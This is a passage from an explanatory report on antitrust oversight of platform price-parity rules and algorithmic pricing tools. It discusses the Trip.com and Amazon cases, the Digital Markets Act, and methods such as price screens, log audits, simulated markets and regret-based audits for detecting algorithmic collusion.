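The long-run concern is higher commissions. A trade association in Yunnan province told Xinhua that platforms had raised them from between 8% and 10% a few years earlier to between 12% and 18%. That fits the theory that commissions rise when hotels cannot steer guests to cheaper platforms, but the figures cover platforms in general and do not show what caused the increase.

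The Chinese regulator also had an aim that the German authority disclaims. It accused Trip.com of worsening "involution", the Chinese term for destructive competition that leaves everybody worse off. MLex's *Trip.com marks China's first antitrust penalty against destructive rivalry* (2026) treats the case as part of a wider government campaign against involution. Protecting hotels from low prices is a separate goal from protecting guests. A cheaper room does not in itself harm the guest who books it, though the lowest-price demand could harm guests by raising prices on other platforms or by leaving hotels too little money for upkeep.

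### The Digital Markets Act

The European Commission can act against parity requirements without proving abuse. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms, sets obligations for companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", including Amazon for its marketplace. Under Article 5(3), a gatekeeper may not prevent businesses from offering the same products on other sites, including their own, at different prices or on different terms.

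In May 2026 the Commission was looking into how Amazon manages prices, according to *Amazon's pricing practices facing EU scrutiny over gatekeeper-law compliance* (Crofts, 2026). The Commission had sent Amazon requests for information and was talking to other businesses in the market, but had not opened a formal investigation into a breach.

Article 5(3) applies more clearly to some of Amazon's price checks than to others. If a seller loses the Buy Box because its own website is cheaper, the penalty discourages it from charging a lower price there, much as a parity clause would. If it loses the Buy Box because an unrelated shop is cheaper, the rule applies less clearly, since the penalty does not restrict the seller's freedom to charge less elsewhere. The rule applies even less clearly to a general cap based on past prices. A finding against Amazon under Article 5(3) might therefore leave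 in place some of the controls that Germany prohibited.

In February, Wolters Kluwer criticised the Commission for leaving the issue to Germany, because shoppers in the other 26 member states would see no change. A decision under the Digital Markets Act would apply throughout the EU and address part of Amazon's complaint about a patchwork of national rules. But the act allows national competition law to impose further obligations on gatekeepers, and the Bundesgerichtshof (2024) held in the earlier Amazon case that section 19a(1), the provision for designating companies, counts as national competition law for this purpose. Amazon's single-market argument may therefore be more persuasive to politicians than to the German court.

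## How authorities can monitor pricing tools

An authority can collect marketplace prices cheaply without the platform's help, but it can rarely tell from a price rise alone what caused it. To find out whether a pricing tool weakened competition, it usually needs data that only the platform has, such as which sellers used the tool and what the tool reacted to. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) reports that studies and consultations are still the most common response in G7 countries.

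The costs in the table are rough comparisons between the methods.

| Method | Data needed | What it can detect | Main source of error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation or market study | Answers from sellers, buyers and platforms | Which tools exist and what worries people | Respondents choose what to tell | Low to moderate |
| Screening public prices | Repeated prices for the same products | Unusual rises, matching and price cycles | Changes in demand or costs can look the same | Low to moderate |
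| Compulsory access to code and logs | Source code, settings and records of price changes | What the tool aims for and reacts to | Code doesn't show how rivals respond | High |
| Tests in a simulated market | A working copy of the tool | How it behaves in chosen situations | Real markets differ from the test | High |
| Regular reports by the platform | Use of each rule, prices and sales | Growing use of a risky option | The platform may leave things out | Low for the authority |
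| Outside monitor | Continuing access to staff, records and software | Breaches of an order or settlement | The order may not cover the real problem | High |

### Consultations and market studies

In June 2025 Canada's Competition Bureau asked the public how common pricing algorithms were, what data they used and what problems they posed for enforcement. It received more than 100 submissions and published the results on 22 January 2026 (Competition Bureau, 2026). Its earlier consultation on artificial intelligence had 28 respondents (Competition Bureau, *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets*, 2025).

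Respondents' four main themes were that algorithmic pricing makes markets more efficient, that it can lead to anticompetitive behaviour, that a lack of transparency about data could cause harm, and that regulation should not stifle innovation. Some called the practice unfair and exploitative, according to Lexpert's *Algorithmic pricing could spur anticompetitive behaviour*. Much of that criticism was about treating groups of consumers differently, and so about personalised prices.

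In their submission, Marty and Warin went further, suggesting that companies might have to hand over their pricing algorithms or detailed logs. They also discussed presuming coordination in concentrated markets where algorithms are common and costs don't explain high prices. Firms there would then have to prove that they had acted independently. In its own submission, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wanted enforcement to depend on economic effects and not on assumptions about how algorithms work.

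The Competition Bureau has adopted none of these proposals. It wrote in its discussion paper that algorithmic pricing can both promote and hurt competition, and that it did not intend the paper to lead to policy recommendations at that stage. When the results came out, acting commissioner Jeanne Pratt said the practice can improve efficiency and choice but carries risks for fairness, transparency and competition.

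A consultation is an inexpensive way to learn which tools are in use, but the people most likely to reply have a stake in the outcome. In Japan, companies and other stakeholders told the competition authority that parallel behaviour by pricing algorithms was "somewhat unrealistic". They may be right, but the authority would need price data to check.

In a market study, the authority collects the data itself. Italy's competition authority began one in 2023 on flights to Sicily and Sardinia. It gathered fares from airline websites and used programs that simulated different customers. In its preliminary report in 2024, the authority found that most of the airlines' pricing tools still relied on rules and human control, and that fares rarely depended on who the customer was.

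Competition authorities from the G7 discussed detection strategies in Ottawa on 1 and 2 October 2025, according to the Competition Bureau's *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic pricing* (2025). It lists delegations from the European Union and every G7 country except the United States. The authorities published an updated compendium of their work on digital markets.

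The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wrote its note on algorithmic pricing for that meeting. The note gives the views of OECD staff, not necessarily those of the G7 authorities. The staff found broad agreement on the risks but only a few cases, and concluded that it was too early to say how much enforcement would follow.

### A screen for the launch of a new tool

Suppose a home-rental platform launches a pricing tool in ten coastal towns in March and plans to launch it in ten similar towns a year later. An authority could collect the listed prices of the same homes every week, from a year before the first launch until a year after it. It would first check that prices in the two groups of towns moved together before March, and then compare how much they changed after the launch.

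| Average listed price per night | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns with the tool | $100 | $112 | +$12 |
| Towns without it | $96 | $101 | +$5 |

The towns without the tool show roughly what would have happened anyway, for example because of inflation. The estimated effect of the tool is therefore $7. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

The averages should include every host in the launch towns, because hosts who choose to use the tool may differ from those who don't. But including every host can make a large effect look small. If a quarter of hosts use the tool and only their prices change, an average rise of $7 across all hosts means that those using the tool charge an average of $28 more.

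A new airport route or festival could raise prices in the launch towns and be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Hosts in the other towns might also raise their prices in response to higher ones nearby, which would make the effect look too small. The authority should choose towns far enough apart that guests don't see them as alternatives. It could also repeat the comparison with an invented launch date six months before the real one. If that comparison also shows a price rise, something other than the tool is probably responsible.

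False alarms multiply when an authority screens many products. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a screen of 1,000 unaffected products will flag about 50 of them. The program that collects the prices also needs regular maintenance, because a small change to a website's layout can break it, as the OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) warns.

A screen can also miss real coordination. The French and German authorities have noted that a cartel's software could vary prices occasionally, for instance when few people are buying, to make them look independently set. And if the platform launches its tool everywhere on the same day, the authority has no towns without it to use as a comparison.

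### Better forecasts or weaker competition

Even a correctly measured price rise could come from better demand forecasts. In the earlier example of a seller with no rivals, a forecast left the average listed price unchanged at 40. But the seller charged more on busy days and sold more on those days, so the average price that buyers paid rose to 42.50. A screen that used only completed sales would show a 6% increase that weaker competition could not have caused.

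Listed prices for every date avoid that mistake, but a higher average price isn't enough to show collusion. In Hickok's model, better information raised the average price even when sellers competed. The authority therefore needs to look at where and when prices rose.

| Further data | If forecasts improved | If competition weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Prices on quiet and busy nights | Lower on quiet nights, higher on busy ones | Higher on both |
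| Bookings on quiet nights | More | Fewer |
| Homes with no close rivals | Prices change there too | Prices hardly change |
| Number of neighbours using the tool | Makes little difference | Larger rise where more use it |
| Logs of the tool's decisions | Prices follow searches and bookings | Prices follow rivals' prices |

The study of German petrol stations linked pricing software to higher margins only where stations had local rivals. It used prices for every minute from 2014 to 2019 at 16,027 stations. In the 2020 version, which the OECD summarises, margins rose by 28% where there were two local stations and both adopted the software. Marty and Warin's figure of around 5% refers to the version published in 2024. The gap between the two figures is a reason not to treat either as exact. But because isolated stations showed no such link, better forecasts are a less likely explanation for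 the higher margins.

Information about how readily guests switch between homes is useful only to a host who has competitors, so it could raise prices in busy neighbourhoods without affecting isolated homes.

An experiment would provide stronger evidence. The platform could remove rivals' prices from the tool's inputs in randomly chosen towns while leaving in the data on searches and bookings. If prices then fell in those towns compared with the others, the tool's reaction to rivals had probably been keeping them up. Rivals' prices can also help predict demand, so the authority would still want to check whether the forecasts had become less accurate. Large digital companies regularly run such experiments, and the OECD suggests that authorities could study past ones or ask for new ones.

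### Code, logs and simulated markets

An authority with an open investigation can usually demand documents and data. Canada's Competition Bureau obtained a court order for information about a company that gives petrol stations pricing guidance. Australia's competition and consumer authority obtained the source code of Trivago, a hotel comparison site, and the authority's data scientists read it line by line.

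The Australian case was about misleading advertising, but it shows what such an investigation involves. Trivago and the authority each hired an expert. The experts disagreed about which inputs mattered most to the algorithm, but agreed that the most prominent offer was not the cheapest in about 66% of listings. This count was clearer evidence than the analysis of the code. The court found that Trivago had misled consumers, and the company had to pay A$44.7 million.

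For Amazon's repricing rules, settings and logs would also be more useful than most of the code. A log could record the time of each price change, the rule that caused it, the rival's price and any limit that applied. An investigator could use the log to see how often a seller's price cut led others to match it. Code is more useful for software that learns, because it shows what the software is designed to maximise, though not necessarily what it has learned to do.

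An authority can test a pricing tool in a simulated market. It gives each of several imaginary sellers a copy of the tool, sets their costs and demand, and calculates the competitive price. It then lets the copies react to each other and sees where prices settle. It can also make one seller cut its price and measure how quickly the others respond.

The number of situations to test grows quickly. Ten sellers who each choose one of four types of rule can form 286 combinations, before the authority considers minimum prices or gaps. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, add that real inputs may differ greatly from simulated ones and that a company could hide bad behaviour during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions.

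Two OECD notes appear to differ on how much access Italy's competition authority had when it examined how Amazon chose the Buy Box offer. The 2025 note says that the authority lacked access to the internal systems and could only observe how the algorithm responded to "laboratory" inputs. The 2023 note lists the case among those where an authority had access to an algorithm and data. In either case, tests on one version of a system can't show how a later version will behave.

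### Reports and outside monitors

A platform can report regularly to an authority, as Trendyol must for three years. The most useful figure would be the number of sellers using each rule on each product. Suppose only 2% of sellers on a marketplace match the Buy Box price, but all four shops selling one running shoe do. The overall figure would look harmless, even though none of the four could expect to gain much from a price cut.

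The authority should be able to check a sample of the reports against the platform's logs. Otherwise a company could define "use" in a way that leaves out sellers who turned the tool on but rarely changed its settings.

An outside monitor has more access but usually a narrower task. A settlement proposed in January 2025 would let the American landlord Cortland use another company's software to set rents only if a court-appointed monitor supervised it. RealPage's settlement also provides for a monitor. These monitors can check whether a company has stopped using rivals' private data, but this check doesn't show that its rents are competitive.

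### Measuring the profit a seller gave up

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that measures a seller's "regret", which is how much more it could have earned by replacing some of its prices with others, given what its rivals charged at the time. The audit doesn't require the tool's code or evidence of an agreement. A seller that competes as well as it can should have very little regret. Sellers that jointly keep prices high should have more, because each passes up the profit from undercutting the others.

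The average regret over T periods is

R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [(σ(pₜ) − c) xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) xₜ(pₜ)].

Here pₜ is the price the seller charged in period t, c is the seller's cost per sale, and xₜ(p) is the amount the seller would have sold in that period at price p. The sum runs over all T periods. The function σ is a rule for replacing prices, such as "whenever the price was 50, charge 37.50 instead", and the audit uses the rule that would have raised profit the most.

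In the earlier two-seller market without costs, each seller sells 100 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is the rival's price. If both charge 50, each earns 2,500 but could have earned 2,812.50 by cutting only its own price to 37.50, so its regret is 312.50. At the competitive price of 33, its regret is zero.

The audit has to check each price separately because a seller with good forecasts can hide its regret in an average. Suppose busy days are as before, quiet days are equally common, and demand on quiet days is only 20 − 2p + r. The rival always charges 50. The seller charges its best price on quiet days but 50 on busy days.

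| | Profit on a quiet day | Profit on a busy day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual prices: 17.50 and 50 | 612.50 | 2,500 | 1,556.25 |
| Best single price: 27.50 | 412.50 | 2,612.50 | 1,512.50 |
| Replace 50 with 37.50 | 612.50 | 2,812.50 | 1,712.50 |

A simpler audit would pass the seller, because no single price would have earned it more. The full audit finds an average regret of 156.25, all of it from busy days. It penalises the seller only for charging more than its own interest would justify, not for raising prices when demand is high.

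### Why the audit needs so much data

An auditor can see what a shop sold at a price of 50 but not what it would have sold at 37.50. Hartline and colleagues therefore require the software to try every price occasionally, at random, and record how likely it was to choose each one. If the software charges 37.50 only 1% of the time, the auditor gives each sale at that price 100 times the weight. A few chance sales can then distort the estimate, so the auditor needs many observations.

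The number of periods that guarantees a reliable result is

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/ε)² × (1/π + 1)²,

where k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest price, ε is the margin of error, π is the smallest chance of choosing any price, and α is the accepted risk of a wrong result. The examples below use a risk of 5%.

| | Detailed audit | Rough audit |
|---|---|---|
| Possible prices | 10 | 3 |
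| Margin of error, as a share of the highest price | 5% | 10% |
| Smallest chance of choosing each price | 1% | 10% |
| Periods needed | 6.8 billion | 1.3 million |
| Time, with a new price every 15 minutes | 193,000 years | 37 years |

These are cautious upper limits, and a better statistical method might need much less data. But even the rough audit would require the software to choose its price at random in 30% of periods, which would cost the seller money. A platform could collect data faster by showing each visitor a different random price, but many buyers would object.

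*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that the software try every price. Instead, the auditor makes the worst plausible assumption about prices for which there is no data. This helps a shop that always charges $2.99 and never $3, but a shop that has tried few prices may still fail the audit because the auditor has to assume too much. The paper acknowledges that the audit still needs a lot of data and best suits busy online markets.

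Hartline and colleagues also show that a seller can pass an audit by appearing to have high costs. In the example where both sellers charge 50, a seller with no costs has a regret of 312.50. If its cost were 25 per sale, 50 would be its best price and its regret would be zero. An auditor who can't rule out a cost of 25 must therefore pass the seller. This would be a serious problem for home rentals, where much of the cost is the host's own time. They suggest that pricing software could record the costs that sellers enter, but Airbnb's published inputs don't include any.

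The audit would also change the law. It compares a seller's price with the best reply to rivals' current prices, without accounting for how rivals will respond later. A shopkeeper who leaves prices alone to avoid a price war would fail, even though courts normally allow this. A host who sets prices badly, as many do in Huang's San Francisco data, would also fail. Hartline and colleagues answer that sellers who use algorithms can easily choose one that passes. It is reasonable to require this of a platform or a large retailer, but not of someone renting out a spare room.

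### High prices without threats

Economists have often attributed high prices set by algorithms to threats, with each seller keeping its price high because it expects rivals to punish a cut. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that threats aren't necessary. In their model, one seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution and never reacts to its rival, while the other learns the most profitable reply. Both earn a substantial share of monopoly profit, although ordinary competition would leave them with almost none.

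The two-seller market shows a weaker version of this effect. If one seller always charges 35.71, the other's best reply is 33.93. Both prices are above the competitive price of 33.33, and both sellers earn more than the competitive profit of 2,222, although neither has threatened the other. The first seller gains because the second reliably responds to its higher price by charging more.

An audit of the second seller would find nothing wrong, because that seller always gives its best reply. The first seller has some regret, since it could earn more in any one period by charging 33.48, but the gain is only about 10 on a profit of 2,232, which an audit with a margin of error of a few per cent would miss.

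In the original model, prices are much further above the competitive level, and the first seller's regret does not disappear over time. Hartline and colleagues therefore argue that their audit would detect that seller. Prices must approach the competitive level if every seller's regret disappears over time, but they need not if only some sellers' regret does. An authority that audits only a marketplace's own tool could miss the seller responsible for the high prices if that seller uses other software.

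Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects to calling the result collusion because only one seller behaves uncompetitively. But he accepts that a regulator may struggle to tell a seller who manipulates the market from one who prices naively, and concludes that regulation must cover both. An authority that searched the logs only for retaliation would find none in this case.

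### Continuous oversight or evidence of harm first

Continuous oversight is most justified where a tool becomes riskier as more sellers use it, as the Turkish authority's economists expected of the matching rule. By the time buyers complain, the platform may have deleted the logs that would show why prices rose. The OECD's *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026) reports growing recognition that enforcement after the event may be too slow for fast-changing digital markets.

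Most of the evidence of higher prices comes from markets with few sellers, while many pricing tools help hosts fill empty nights or shops respond to price cuts. Permanently auditing every tool would be expensive and would produce false alarms. Marty and Warin, who favour stronger powers, warn that strict rules could discourage companies from adopting useful tools. They suggest that authorities watch concentrated markets with transparent prices most closely.

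An authority could require platforms to keep logs all the time but examine the logs itself only when something suggests a problem. This would preserve the evidence without requiring anyone to study every price. For example, the authority might investigate when more than half the sellers of a product use the same matching rule and the product has fewer than six serious competitors. Musolff found that resetting raised prices for products with that few competitors. The one-half threshold is arbitrary, and the authority would need to adjust it after seeing how many false alarms it produced.

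Logs would also make frequent software updates easier to handle. If a platform changes its tool every week, a test of the current version may reveal little about prices several months earlier. The platform should keep old versions, record when each was in use and report major changes to the tool's aim or its use of rivals' data. Software that learns can change its behaviour between updates, so the authority would also need records of the prices it set.

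Source code can be a valuable trade secret, and a leak could help competitors or sellers who want to game the tool. An authority can reduce the risk by asking for logs first and inspecting code on the company's premises. The logs need protection too, because they reveal sellers' minimum prices and strategies. If competing sellers saw the logs, the monitoring could make it easier for them to coordinate.

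Authorities have been hiring people who can monitor pricing tools. According to the OECD's 2023 note, 11 of 35 authorities surveyed had a data unit in 2019, and 19 of 32 had one in 2022. But of the 16 authorities with data units that gave staff figures, only Poland's reported that data scientists made up more than 6% of its non-administrative staff. Countries could share specialists between regulators, as Singapore does through a central government team.

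Small platforms would find regular audits much harder to afford. An audit costing €100,000 would be trivial for Amazon but would have taken about 3% of Ageras's revenue in 2018. Such costs could protect large marketplaces from new competitors. But exempting small platforms altogether would be a mistake, because Ageras was small and still discouraged its accountants from bidding low. A small platform could keep basic logs, record the reasons for major changes to its tool, and face a full audit only after a complaint or a suspicious price pattern. In the Ageras case, one accountancy firm's complaint and the company's presentation revealed the problem without a statistical audit.
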